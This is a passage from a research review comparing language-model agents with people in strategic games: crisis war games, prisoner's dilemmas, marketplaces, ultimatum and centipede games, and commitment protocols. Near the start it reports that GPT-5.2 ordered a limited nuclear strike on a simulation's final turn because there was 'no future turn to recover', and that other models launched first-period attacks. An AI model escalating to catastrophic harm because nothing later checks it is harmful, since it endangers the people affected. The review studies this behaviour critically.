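GPT-5.2's average action rose from 78 points, which corresponds to a conventional assault, to 200, which falls between deploying nuclear weapons and testing one. In one 15-turn game, it was losing when it reached the last turn. It wrote that there was "no future turn to recover" and ordered a limited nuclear strike, which won the game.

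This fits the theory of repeated games, in which players no longer benefit from restraint in the last turn. A player's restraint over 14 turns is therefore little evidence of what it will do in the fifteenth. Claude and Gemini both made the mistake of relying on GPT-5.2's earlier restraint to predict its last turn.

The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, some of which described a threat to the nation's survival. Payne acknowledges that the design can't fully separate the two effects. The paper mentions earlier rounds in which GPT-5.2 held back in one of the same survival scenarios when nothing enforced the deadline, but it gives no figures for this, which would be the right comparison. The sample is also small. If deadlines made no difference, a gap as large as the one in GPT-5.2's win rate would still arise by chance about 6% of the time.

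### The fear of being attacked first

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) uses a much simpler crisis. In each period, two agents simultaneously choose to attack or do nothing, and any attack ends the game. The prompt ranks the outcomes as in the prisoner's dilemma: attacking a peaceful opponent is best, followed by mutual peace, mutual attack, and being attacked while doing nothing. The program stops after ten periods, but the agents don't know how many there will be.

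Here an agent may attack even if it would prefer lasting peace. Suppose an agent gets 3 if it attacks alone, 2 if neither attacks, 1 if both attack and 0 if only the other attacks. Suppose also that peace gives 2 again in every further period, and that there is always an even chance of another period. Lasting peace is then worth 4 on average, more than the 3 from attacking alone. But if the agent thinks the chance that the other will attack this period is above one half, it does better by attacking, and the other agent may reason the same way.

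Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Both agents would gain if they could bind themselves not to attack, because each could then safely do nothing. A promise is not enough, since an agent planning an attack would make the same promise. Punishment can replace commitment in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, but not here, because the first attack ends the game.

Chupilkin ran this baseline and three variations 20 times each with four models, for a total of 320 games. One variation added a third agent, one told the agents there were exactly ten periods, and one let them post public messages. The table shows how many games ended in war. Some figures for individual models are calculated from the totals and differences Chupilkin reports.

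| Model | Baseline | Three agents | Known end | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Gemini | 90% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75% | 95% | 100% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet | 0% | 30% | 100% | 0% |
| All four | 65% | 81% | 100% | 42.5% |

In the baseline, 51 of the 52 wars began in the first period, before either agent could learn anything about the other. GPT-5 explained one such attack by writing that "attacking guarantees I avoid the worst payoff". Both agents attacked in about half of the baseline wars.

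With three agents, wars would be more common even if no agent changed its behaviour, because there are more potential attackers. But each agent was also more likely to attack. By the end of the game, 62% of them had attacked, compared with 49% in the baseline.

When agents could send messages, the number of first-period wars fell from 51 to 33, which accounts for the whole drop in war. No agent had received a message when it made those choices, because agents could read each other's messages only from the next period onwards. Chupilkin attributes the drop to signalling and reciprocity, but the prompt's mention of a public channel, or the prospect of talking later, must have made the agents more peaceful. The messages themselves may have helped to keep the peace afterwards, but only one baseline war began after the first period, so there were almost no later wars to prevent.

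When the agents knew the last period, every game ended in war, and 60 of the 80 did so in the first period. Chupilkin describes this as standard backward induction, and some models reasoned that way explicitly. But immediate war is only one reasonable prediction, because the prompt ranks the outcomes without giving numbers and doesn't make clear whether each peaceful period has its own payoff. If the payoffs are 3, 2, 1 and 0 and add up over time, an agent that expects both sides to attack in period 10 gets a total of 3 either by attacking a peaceful opponent in period 9 or by waiting, which gives it 2 for peace and then 1. If the payoff for peace were slightly higher, waiting would be better, and peace could last until the final period.

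### How far the prompts explain the aggression

Payne's scenarios push the models towards escalation. One tells both leaders that "the side that strikes first will likely survive and dominate", and others warn that backing down will cost them their allies. The rules also reward the more extreme action with territory. It is therefore not so surprising that no model ever chose any of the eight concessions on the list, or that 20 of the 21 games reached the level Payne classes as tactical nuclear use. (That class includes every option scored at 450 or more, two of which are only threats.)

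Payne replies that the three models behaved very differently under the same prompts, and that each kept its own style whichever country it led. The prompts therefore didn't determine everything, but they could still have made all three models more aggressive. Running the same rules with neutral scenarios would help to measure any such effect.

A second objection is that the models can recognize that nothing is at stake. Chupilkin's prompt describes "a repeated strategic game", and Payne's States Alpha and Beta are plainly invented. A model might attack more readily because nobody can get hurt, or less readily because the scenario resembles a safety test. Since the error could go either way, the rates of war and nuclear use are poor guides to what these models would do in a real crisis. Comparisons between conditions that differ in only one respect are more reliable. Chupilkin's prompt described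 a game in every condition, yet Claude Sonnet went from no wars to 20 out of 20 when it was told the number of periods.

The objection is weaker for simulated shopping, because an agent that knows a restaurant is fictional has no obvious reason to accept the restaurant's offer before seeing the others.

### The first proposal usually wins

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a market in which assistant agents buy for customers and service agents sell for businesses, either restaurants or contractors. An assistant searches a catalogue and writes to some of the businesses it finds. The businesses' agents answer questions and send order proposals, each with a list of items and a price. The proposals arrive separately, and the assistant can pay for the first one or wait for others.

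A business that proposes first has an advantage because the customer may buy before its rivals have made an offer. It isn't a leader in the sense used in this report, though, because its rivals don't see its proposal and respond to it.

The researchers tested two kinds of order. To test the order of the search results, they listed three identical businesses in different positions. The strongest models chose each position about equally often, while the small Qwen3-4B favoured the third. The order in which proposals arrived made far more difference, as the figures in Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* summary show:

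| Model | Chose first proposal | Chose second | Chose third |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.3% | 0% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 80% | 13.3% | 6.7% |

Bansal and colleagues conclude from results like these that responding first gives a business a 10 to 30 times advantage, which their abstract calls an advantage for "response speed over quality". This figure is the ratio of how often assistants chose the first proposal to how often they chose the third. For Claude it is 93.3 to 6.7, or 14 to 1. GPT-4.1's ratio was below the range when it hired contractors, at 4.5 to 1.

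The exact ratios mean little. All the percentages are multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests about 15 purchases per model. If Claude had made one more purchase from the third business instead of the first, its ratio would have fallen from 14 to 6.5. But the preference for the first proposal is far too strong to be chance, since an assistant indifferent to order would choose it a third of the time.

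The ratio also doesn't measure how much quality an assistant would give up for speed. The paper describes no difference in quality between the competing proposals in this test. If they were equally good, the customer lost nothing by accepting the first one. To measure the trade-off, the researchers could make the later proposals steadily cheaper and find the discount at which an assistant starts to wait.

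Always taking the first proposal might leave customers worse off, even when every restaurant is suitable. Suppose three suitable restaurants set their prices independently, with every price from $8 to $12 equally likely. On average, the first proposal costs $10 and the cheapest of the three costs $9. In this market, a satisfied customer values a meal at twice the average price, here $20, so taking the first proposal reduces the customer's average gain from $11 to $10. The loss is larger if the first proposal might lack something the customer needs, because a meal that doesn't meet every requirement is worth nothing.

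Bansal and colleagues suggest that this bias toward the first proposal helps explain why customers did worse when searches returned more businesses. Raising the number of results from 3 to 100 cut the customers' total gain by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4 but by only 4.3% with GPT-4o, even though GPT-4o accepted the first proposal every time in the other test. Most of the loss therefore probably came from something else, such as contacting unsuitable businesses.

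Microsoft points out that the market's design also matters. The assistants had no experience of earlier purchases, so they couldn't learn that waiting helps. Replying quickly helps only if the market delivers proposals as they arrive. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, a market in which Claude agents traded belongings for the company's staff, the software called on the agents in random order, so an agent would have gained nothing by replying faster.

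### Tests on later models

Newer models may be more patient, but later studies mostly test whether models favour certain positions in a list, not whether they wait for better offers. Kireyev (2026), in *PriceBench*, gave 28 models, including GPT-5.4, thousands of choices between hotels. Five small models chose the first hotel listed 88% to 100% of the time, regardless of its features. The other 23 responded to the hotels' features, though some still favoured one position. Kireyev presents this as a check for the bias that Bansal and colleagues found, but all the hotels appeared in a single prompt, so the models never had to decide whether to wait for another offer. Magentic Marketplace had already shown that a model can ignore list order and still take the first proposal. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) reports a strong bias towards early options among shopping agents, so list order still affects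 some agents too.

Sellers can also settle on a buyer too early. In one example from *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026), three buyers opened with bids between $9.00 and $10.50. An untrained seller agent pursued the highest bidder, who could pay up to $25.40, and never spoke to a buyer who could pay $40.11. After training on such negotiations, the agent quoted its list price of $34.99 to all three before choosing whom to bargain with. The untrained agent may have followed the highest bid rather than the earliest, but it made a similar mistake by treating an opening offer as good evidence of what the buyer would finally pay.

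An opening offer can also shape the price even if nobody accepts it. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) reports that the first offer in a simulated trading market served as an anchor that pulled later offers towards it. If a seller opened, other sellers had to undercut that offer to make a sale, so their offers stayed close to it. But buyers' first offers also clustered around it, even though no rule required them to. Some of this could be sensible, since an offer contains information about what the other side will accept.

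The same difficulty affects *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of supply contracts. The correlation between opening and final quantities was 0.911 when buyers proposed first and much lower when sellers did. But different types of buyer opened with different quantities. A buyer that needs more will probably ask for more and end up with more, even if the opening offer has no influence of its own. An experimenter could separate the effect of the opening offer from that of the buyer's type by choosing the offer at random.

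## Comparison with experiments on people

People also depart from what theory predicts, so when a model does, it may be playing as people do or in a way of its own. The difference matters to an opponent because decades of research on how people play these games help only against a model that plays the same way. Studies have directly compared models with people in the prisoner's dilemma, rock-paper-scissors, bargaining, and the ultimatum and centipede games. Researchers appear to have tested several other findings, on move order and promises, only in people.

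### When nobody sees the first move

In Battle of the Sexes, people act as though moving first matters even when the second player can't see the move, although in theory it should make no difference. *Beyond Normal Form Invariance* (Hammond, 2007) cites several experiments in which pairs under this condition met at the first mover's favourite event more often than at the other one. Cooper, DeJong and colleagues ran one of these, reported in *Forward Induction in the Battle-of-the-Sexes Games* (1993), but they mainly tested a different signal, in which one player could take a guaranteed payment instead of playing. Turning it down should lead the other player to expect a move towards the first player's favourite event, since only meeting there would justify giving up the payment. The option changed how people played, but the researchers found only limited support for this reasoning.

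Hammond explains the advantage of an unseen first move as unspoken communication. If the first mover could talk after moving, it would announce its favourite event, and the second mover would have reason to believe it. Both players can work this out, so they can behave as if they had talked.

According to *Normative conflict and history dependence*, people have failed to coordinate in up to 60% of one-shot games, so they could benefit from help. With the payoffs used in this report, players in the mixed equilibrium would fail to coordinate 56% of the time.

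Rapoport (*Order of Play in Strategically Equivalent Games in Extensive Form*, 1997) suggested testing the two-player game but chose a three-player version because the effect might be too obvious with two. Each of 36 students picked one of three options and earned nothing unless all three players in the group picked the same one. Every option paid $10 to one player, $6 to another and $2 to the third. The computer announced an order of play, kept the choices hidden and formed new groups after each trial.

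The students picked the first player's favourite option 63% of the time. A player who ignored the order would have picked it a third of the time. Fourteen of the 36 students followed the order in at least 17 of their 20 trials, while others seem to have ignored it. If the three players chose independently at these rates, all three would pick the first player's favourite in only about 25% of trials.

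Move order also affected people in a game with less need for coordination. In groups of five, each player requested points from a shared pool, and nobody got anything if the requests added up to more than the pool. When players knew only that the pool held between 0 and 1,000 points, the first player asked for 182 on average and the fifth for 121, although no player saw the earlier requests. In a previous experiment where players did see them, the averages were 205 and 125. Order had no significant effect when everyone knew that the pool held exactly 500.

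The effect is not always this large. Weber, Camerer and Knez (2004) found in *Timing and Virtual Observability in Ultimatum Bargaining and “Weak Link” Coordination Games* that the order of unseen moves affected play in both games they tested, but "not substantially". In a later replication of the weak-link game, the effect disappeared when players changed groups at random between rounds. The order of unseen moves therefore seems to help people mainly when they need a way to choose between equilibria.

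No comparable result exists for language models. A model that had picked up this habit from people would favour the earlier mover, while one that followed standard theory would not. An experimenter would have to vary the order of players and options in the prompt, because many models favour the first item in a list.

### Leading when the follower can see

Experiments in which people play competing firms show how they respond to a leader whose move they can see. Suppose the price is 30 minus the two firms' total output, and each unit costs 6 to make. If the firms choose simultaneously, each produces 8 in equilibrium and earns 64. If one firm chooses first, it should produce 12, and the follower's best response is 6. The leader then earns 72 and the follower 36.

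In *Stackelberg Beats Cournot*, Huck, Müller and Normann (2001) had people play both versions of such a market. Total output was higher when one firm led, as theory predicts, but play differed markedly from the leader-follower equilibrium. The researchers attributed this difference to followers' dislike of earning less than the leader. In the example, a follower that responds to the leader's output of 12 by producing 8 instead of 6 lowers its own profit by 4 and the leader's by 24. Leaders who expect this response have reason to produce less.

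A leader facing people therefore has to allow for resentment as well as mistakes. No comparable test of models exists. In the card-game experiment described earlier, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 played close to a best response once they had read the opponent's strategy. But those games were zero-sum, so a follower couldn't hurt the leader by giving up some of its own payoff.

Huck and Müller's test of Bagwell's result also has no counterpart with language models. Huck and Müller varied how accurately the follower saw the leader's move. Bagwell's argument predicts that the leader loses the advantage of moving first when the follower sees the move imperfectly, but experienced players kept it. Any model that can play the game with a perfect signal could easily play it with a noisy one.

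### Learning the other player's choice

In *Thinking through Uncertainty*, Shafir and Tversky (1992) had students play one-shot prisoner's dilemmas and sometimes told them what the other player had chosen. The students cooperated 3% of the time when they knew the other player had defected, 16% when they knew the other player had cooperated, and 37% when they didn't know.

This is hard to reconcile with ordinary reasoning about payoffs. The other player has either cooperated or defected, so a student who would defect in both cases should also defect without knowing which applies. The cooperation rate when the other player's choice is unknown should therefore lie between 3% and 16%. Shafir and Tversky suggested that people often don't think through each case separately, and that some may act as though their own cooperation made the other player's more likely.

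Language models may do something similar. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, models cooperated more when the other player was likely to choose as they did. That likelihood is no longer a reason to cooperate once the other player's choice is known, so a model that relies on it should also cooperate most when the choice is unknown. Running Shafir and Tversky's three conditions on a model would test this with only three versions of one prompt.

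People respond differently when the first player knows that their move will be seen. In *The Sequential Prisoner's Dilemma* (2001), Clark and Sefton found that the leader's choice was the strongest influence on the follower's. Unlike in Shafir and Tversky's experiment, a leader who cooperates in this game is deliberately trusting the follower. Followers returned the cooperation less often as they gained experience and when doing so cost them more. A leader who cooperates can therefore do better against people than the theory of the one-shot game implies, though not reliably. It is unknown whether the leader would also do better against a model.

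### Promises

The best-known experiment on promises is *Promises and Partnership* (Charness and Dufwenberg, 2006). Player A could end the game with $5 for each player or trust player B. If trusted, B could keep $14 and leave A with nothing, or take $10 and give A a five-in-six chance of $12. Without messages, 56% of A players trusted B and 44% of B players chose the $10 option. When B could first write A a message, these figures rose to 74% and 67%.

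Charness and Dufwenberg explained this by guilt. B's promise raises A's expectations, and B dislikes disappointing them. Alternatively, people may dislike breaking their word, whatever the other person expects. Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, separated the two explanations by switching some partners after they had exchanged messages. The person deciding knew about the switch, but the new partner did not. Some people therefore faced a partner who expected cooperation because somebody else had promised it.

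About 73% of people cooperated after making a promise to their partner, compared with about 54% when the partner had received the promise from someone else. Expectations were similar in both cases, so guilt alone can't explain the difference. People seem to care about keeping promises they made themselves.

The main reason not to compare human promise-keeping with the 56.6% deviation rate in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* is that Shi and colleagues assigned the announcements, so the models were closer to Vanberg's switched partners than to people who had given their word. The deviation rate also includes changes that help everyone, while the human experiments count only whether B cooperated. And people who choose to make a promise may have been more likely to cooperate in the first place.

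The models in *When Agents Lie* wrote their own announcements, which makes for a better comparison with people, but they never played the same games without announcements. That baseline is needed because players may cooperate even without communicating. In Charness and Dufwenberg's experiment, 44% of B players cooperated without any message, so much of the 67% cooperation rate with messages was not due to communication.

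Vanberg's design would suit language models well because a model receives even its own promise only as text in the next prompt. The referee could show a model the same promise in both cases and change only the sentence that names its author. If the model kept the promise equally often in both cases, authorship would not affect its choices the way it affects people's.

### Partners who stay and partners who change

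*Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026) compared five small open models with people from a 2022 experiment. Over 100 rounds, people cooperated 56.1% of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5% when partners changed. It is sensible to cooperate less when partners change, because players can't punish a partner they won't meet again.

Most of the models did not respond this way. Qwen 2.5 cooperated in every round under both conditions. When partners changed, Gemma's cooperation rate fell only from 93% to 88%, and Phi's rose from 28% to 50%. Each model played only once per condition, so Phi's increase may not be repeatable.

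To disguise the game, Gao and Raffo called the moves blue and yellow, but blue always meant cooperating and always came first in the prompt. Qwen's perfect record of cooperation may therefore reflect a bias toward the first option or the letter B. Swapping the colours in half of the games would have ruled this out.

With changing partners, all five models also earned more than people did. Under these payoffs, two players' average score depends only on how often they cooperate, so the higher scores show that the models cooperated more, not that they played better. An opponent that always defected against Qwen would earn 4 points a round, while Qwen would earn 0.

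Newer models handle changing partners more like people. In CoopEval, they too cooperated less when their partners changed.

Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, tested whether six models responded to the chance of another round as people had in a 2005 experiment. Mutual cooperation paid 65 points and mutual defection 35, while a lone defector got 100 and the other player 10. Grim trigger makes cooperation worthwhile when the chance of another round is at least 54%. The table shows how often each group or model cooperated:

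| | Told there is one round | Told 0% chance of another round | 50% chance | 75% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 10.3% | 9.2% | 27.4% | 37.6% |
| All six models | 16.2% | 33.3% | 38.4% | 37.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 37.5% | 100% | 100% | 98.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25.0% | 62.5% | 65.2% | 65.9% |
| GPT-4o | 21.9% | 31.2% | 48.4% | 36.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 12.5% | 3.1% | 22.7% | 13.5% |
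| o1 | 0% | 3.1% | 9.0% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 0% | 1.6% | 0.8% |

When there was a 75% chance of another round, the models' average cooperation rate was almost exactly the same as people's. But that average combines models that almost always cooperated with models that almost never did, and only GPT-4o's rate was close to it.

The first two columns describe the same game, since a 0% chance of another round means there is only one. People treated the two descriptions alike. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cooperated 37.5% of the time when the description didn't mention another round, and every time when it gave a 0% chance of one. Zheng and colleagues suggest that merely mentioning possible future rounds made the models more cooperative. Both Claude models did cooperate more, but DeepSeek-V3 cooperated less.

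An earlier study, *Nicer Than Humans* (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, 2024), found that Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 cooperated more than people typically do and readily forgave opponents that defected less than 30% of the time. However, these opponents moved at random, regardless of what the models did. Defecting is the best response to such an opponent in every round, so cooperating lowered the models' scores and did not make their opponents more likely to cooperate.

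### A habit that beats one opponent and loses to another

Zheng and colleagues also compared the models with 90 people in a version of rock-paper-scissors where beating scissors with rock earned extra. In equilibrium, a player chooses paper half the time and rock and scissors a quarter of the time each. Both people and models used the three moves about equally often. This is weak evidence of faulty reasoning, because players weren't told the exact payoffs and could discover the bonus only by playing.

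In 40% of people and 50% of the model runs, the next move depended significantly on whether the player had just won, lost or tied. A gap that size would arise by chance about 15% of the time, so the two groups may be equally prone to such patterns. People's patterns varied, but many models shared a tendency to switch after a loss to the move that their last choice would have beaten, for example from paper to rock.

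Two programs showed how this habit leads to losses. After winning, the first usually repeated its move, while the second usually switched to the move it had just beaten. Suppose a model plays paper, loses to scissors, and then switches to rock. The first program probably plays scissors again and loses, but the second probably switches to paper and wins again.

The results fit this closely. Over 50 rounds, the models won an average of 4.5 more rounds than they lost against the first program and lost 6.4 more than they won against the second. People beat both programs, by 2.0 and 6.4 rounds. Against the second program, people became more likely to repeat a winning move, which was the right response because that program usually repeated its losing move. The models hardly changed their play, so they may have beaten the first program more by luck than by working out what it was doing.

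A player who knew the programs' rules could have won about 30 more rounds than it lost, and neither group came close to that. The models again differed greatly from one another. Against the second program, Claude 3.7 Sonnet finished slightly ahead, while DeepSeek-R1 lost 20 more rounds than it won. Each model played each program only three times, so the exact scores are uncertain.

### Offers that the other side can refuse

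In the one-offer version of the ultimatum game, a proposer offers to split a sum of money, and both players get nothing if the responder refuses. A responder who cares only about money should accept any positive amount, so by backward induction the proposer should offer as little as possible. But people often refuse offers below 20% of the sum, and proposers usually offer about 40%. A responder who is willing to give up money to reject an unfair offer effectively has a credible threat, even without a contract.

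In *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026) gave ten models the instructions from a 2011 ultimatum game experiment in India. The instructions spell out why a money-maximising responder would accept any offer, which helps explain why people in that experiment offered only 19% of the money on average. The researchers also ran a dictator game with the models, in which the other player must accept whatever it gets. A proposer that takes the risk of refusal into account should offer more in the ultimatum game than in the dictator game.

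| Model | Average ultimatum offer | Offered more than in the dictator game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 45% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37% | No |
| GPT-4o | 34% | No |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 28% | Yes, except at the highest stake |
| GPT-4 | 23% | No |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 20% | Yes |
| Kimi K1.5 | 6% | No |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | Yes |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2% | No |

The models' offers range from almost nothing to almost half, with Claude Opus 4.1 closest to the human average. Five of the models gave more to a player who couldn't refuse than to one who could, so their offers in the ultimatum game can't be a response to the threat of refusal.

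The Indian experiment varied the stakes from 20 to 20,000 rupees, or from under two hours of local wages to about 1,600 hours. As the stakes rose, proposers offered a smaller share and responders refused low offers less often. Gemini 1.5 Pro was the only model that steadily offered a smaller share as the stakes rose, and it offered almost nothing even at the lowest stakes. The models had no real money to lose, but a model that predicted human responders well would still have offered a smaller share at higher stakes.

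No human or artificial responder answered the models' offers, so it is unclear which models would have earned the most. GPT-5.1's 45% offer might reflect generosity or caution.

### Taking turns with a growing pot

In the centipede game, two players take turns deciding whether to take most of a growing pot or pass. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (Saponara, Abels and colleagues, 2026) uses a six-turn version in which the pot starts at 40 and grows by 40 each turn. A player who takes gets three quarters of the pot, and the other player gets the rest. If the last player passes, both players get nothing in one variant and split the pot equally in the other.

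The last player does best by taking, so the player before should take one turn earlier, and the same reasoning applies at each turn back to the first. The first player should therefore take at once, which gives them 30 points and the second player 10. If both passed until the last turn, they would receive 60 and 180. Passing on the first turn is still a reasonable gamble. It gives the first player 20 points if the second player takes, and 90 if the second player passes and the first player then takes. On average, this is better than taking at once if the second player has more than a one-in-seven chance of passing.

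The researchers compared eight models with about 160 people in each variant. The models had to answer without reasoning first. GPT-5.4 Nano, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 4 took the pot at nearly every opportunity. GPT-5.1 always passed in the variant with an equal split. GPT-5.4, released less than six months later, always took from the third turn onwards. On average, the models' probabilities of taking differed from people's by 0.32 in the first variant and 0.46 in the second.

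Part of this gap comes from comparing one model with a group of people. A person who always took the pot would also be far from the group's average. To give the models more variety, Saponara and colleagues told them how much weight to put on the other player's payoff, using values measured in the human sample. This shrank the gaps by an average of 25% and 36%. But in the variant with no equal split, a player that tossed a coin each turn still matched people better than six of the eight models.

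A model can match people closely without understanding the game. GPT-5.4 Mini matched them best in the equal-split variant, although it had less than a 23% chance of passing a comprehension test on the game.

How researchers collect choices can also affect how people play. Hu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Method Effects in Centipede Games*, found that people stop later when they state in advance the turn on which they would take the pot than when they play turn by turn. Asking them for a separate decision at every possible turn made little difference compared with turn-by-turn play. Saponara and colleagues questioned the models about each turn separately, so a fair human comparison should use people who either played turn by turn or made a separate decision for every possible turn.

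### The same surplus from different bargaining

In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2025) recruited 216 people to trade coloured chips in groups of three. Each player had different private values for the colours, so trades could benefit both sides. The researchers then repeated every game with GPT-4o and with Gemini 1.5 Pro, using the same starting chips and values.

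GPT-4o's groups gained about as much from trading as people did, and Gemini's gained less. Both models bargained very differently from people. People tended to propose trades of roughly equal numbers of chips, even though the chips had different values. The models often offered more chips than they asked for, sometimes five for one, and other players seldom refused. Many of the models' proposals would have reduced the group's total gain.

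People and models traded only within their own groups here, so their equal results don't show who would win in a mixed group. A proposer that gives up five chips for one loses little when its partners are equally generous, but a person who noticed the habit could wait for such offers and accept only those. Akata and colleagues had people play against GPT-4, but in matrix games where neither side could make an offer.

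### Familiar games and real likenesses

A model may resemble people because text about these games is common, and some of that text describes the experiments that researchers use for comparison. In one ultimatum game, DeepSeek-R1 wrote, "I remember from studies that people don't always act purely rationally", and recalled that proposers tend to offer 30% to 40%. An offer based on that memory would look human but would not show how the model would behave in an unfamiliar game. Knowing the findings did not make DeepSeek-R1 follow them, however, since its most common offer was a single rupee.

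Renaming the moves is a weak safeguard against a model recognising a familiar game. Gao and Raffo's blue and yellow game has the payoffs of a standard prisoner's dilemma, which a model could still recognise. Changing the payoffs so that the right answer changes is a better test. When Georgousis and colleagues did this with rock-paper-scissors, many models still played each move a third of the time, as they would in the standard game.

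Memory of human results explains less in the centipede game. Saponara and colleagues used less familiar variants of the game and asked the models either to choose for themselves or to predict what a participant would choose. The models gave largely the same answers in both cases. If they had been drawing on knowledge of human results, asking for a prediction should have brought that knowledge out.

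Similar average results are poor evidence that models behave like people, especially when the average combines several models. A particular model's behavior is more convincing evidence if it shifts in the same direction as people's when the game changes. Some recent models pass this test in the prisoner's dilemma, where they cooperate less when the game is likely to end soon. Few models pass it when the stakes change in the ultimatum game, and the models in the rock-paper-scissors experiment hardly adjusted to a new opponent.

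The models also differ from one another far more than the human averages differ from the models' average. Someone about to play a particular model will probably learn more from a few games against it than from experiments on people, which are more useful for deciding what to test.

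## Protecting an agent that faces an opponent

Anyone who sends a language model agent to bargain, bid or compete must decide what to let the opponent see and when. According to game theory, the agent should commit first and visibly if the opponent's best response to the commitment helps the agent. If that response would hurt it, the agent should hide its move or wait until the opponent has chosen.

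### When to lead and when to wait

Applying the rule means listing the moves the agent could commit to, then working out the opponent's best response to each and the agent's resulting payoff. If the highest of these payoffs is more than the agent can expect when neither side sees the other's move, the agent should lead.

The commitment must still bind the agent after the opponent responds, since that is often when the agent has the most to gain by switching. *Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments* (2026) defines a leader's promise of payment as staying in force after the follower has chosen. In those games the order of promises is also separate from the order of moves, so the player who acts last can commit first.

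In a price negotiation, a seller's commitment is worth much more if the seller knows what the buyer will pay. Suppose an item costs the seller $40, and the buyer's value is equally likely to lie anywhere from $20 to $100. The best fixed price is $70. At that price, half of the buyers who would pay more than $40 don't buy, and the seller earns $11.25 per buyer on average. The seller would earn the same average by charging each buyer who values the item above $40 a price halfway between $40 and that buyer's value. But a seller who knew each buyer's value could commit to a price just below it and earn nearly $22.50. The buyer should therefore hide its value, and a seller who doesn't know that value has little reason to rush to commit.

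In a sealed auction, an agent should hide its bid whatever the payment rule. Suppose three bidders value an item at $90, $65 and $40, as in an example from *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026). If the winner pays its own bid and the first bidder offers $60, a rival who sees the offer can win with $61. If the winner pays only the second-highest bid, the first bidder can offer the full $90 and expect to pay $65. But a seller who learns of the $90 bid can raise the price to $89 by having an accomplice bid that amount.

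Sealing a bid protects an agent less if rivals can guess the bid. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) reports that GPT-4o bid 82% to 88% of its value for the item whether the winner paid the highest, second-highest or third-highest bid. Bidding below value makes sense when the winner pays the highest bid, but it is a mistake when the winner pays the second-highest. A rival who knew that this model valued an item at $34 could expect it to bid roughly $28 to $30.

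A defender who randomizes a patrol schedule can publish the odds but must hide where the guard will be each night. Suppose a guard can protect one of two warehouses, and a thief can take $3,000 from the first or $1,000 from the second if it is unguarded. If the guard always protects the first, the thief takes $1,000 from the second. If the guard picks the first at random three nights in four, the thief expects $750 from either warehouse, even knowing the odds. A thief who learns the guard's location each night expects $1,500, so a leaked random schedule is worse for the defender than always guarding the first warehouse.

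The rule rests on theory, since no published experiment appears to have given a language model the same game in both roles. The safeguards that put it into practice have uneven support:

| Safeguard | What it protects | Evidence from AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Commit-and-reveal | A move that must stay hidden until both sides have chosen | A deployed system, but no measured gain |
| Random draws outside the model | A mixed strategy | Direct tests on six models |
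| A separate program that holds the limit | A budget or lowest price | Use in a benchmark, with no comparison |
| Waiting for several offers | The price | An example from one trained seller |
| Testing the actual pairing | Against habits of a particular model | Studies in which results differ by model |
| Limits on authority | Against promises the owner can't afford | Shop trials with no control group |

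### Commit-and-reveal

If both sides trust an operator, the operator's software can keep their moves hidden. In the experiments by Lorè and colleagues, the program stored one agent's message while the other wrote, then released both together. Without a trusted operator, the agents can use a hash function, which turns any text into a string of fixed length. The same text always gives the same string, but nobody can feasibly recover an unpredictable text from its string or find two texts with the same string.

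A round of rock-paper-scissors would go like this:

1. Each agent's software picks a move, generates a long random string, and stores both.
2. It computes the hash of the move and the random string together, and sends only the hash.
3. Once both hashes have arrived, each side sends its move and its random string.
4. Each side recomputes the other's hash. If it matches, the other side has not changed its move.

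Without the random string, the opponent could compute the hashes of "rock", "paper" and "scissors" and see which one it had received. A longer list of moves helps little, because a computer can hash every whole-dollar price up to $100,000 in a fraction of a second. A random string of 32 bytes has about 10^77 possible values, far too many to try. The agent must also use a new string each time, because an opponent that has seen the old one could use it to test the three moves in the next round.

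The hashed text should also include the player's name and the round. Otherwise, an opponent that wins on a match could win every round of matching pennies by copying the agent's hash, waiting for the agent to reveal its coin and string, and then sending both back.

A losing player can still refuse to reveal. If there is no penalty for staying silent, the player who reveals second can abandon every losing round of matching pennies and average 0.5 instead of 0. The protocol therefore needs a deadline and a penalty, such as counting silence as a loss, and someone has to enforce it.

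The software has to store the move because a model in an ordinary chat has nowhere to keep it secret. In *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) proved that an agent that has only the public conversation cannot both keep a secret hidden and answer consistently with it. Suppose two words still fit everything said in a game of hangman, and the player guesses a letter that only one of them contains. The right answer depends on which word the agent chose, but the conversation is the same in both cases, so the model's answer can't depend on the choice.

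The researchers also split conversations into branches. In one branch they asked the agent for its secret, and in the others they asked whether the secret was another word that fitted. Standard chat models of all sizes failed this test, as did existing memory systems built to retrieve old facts. Agents with a private working memory could stay consistent.

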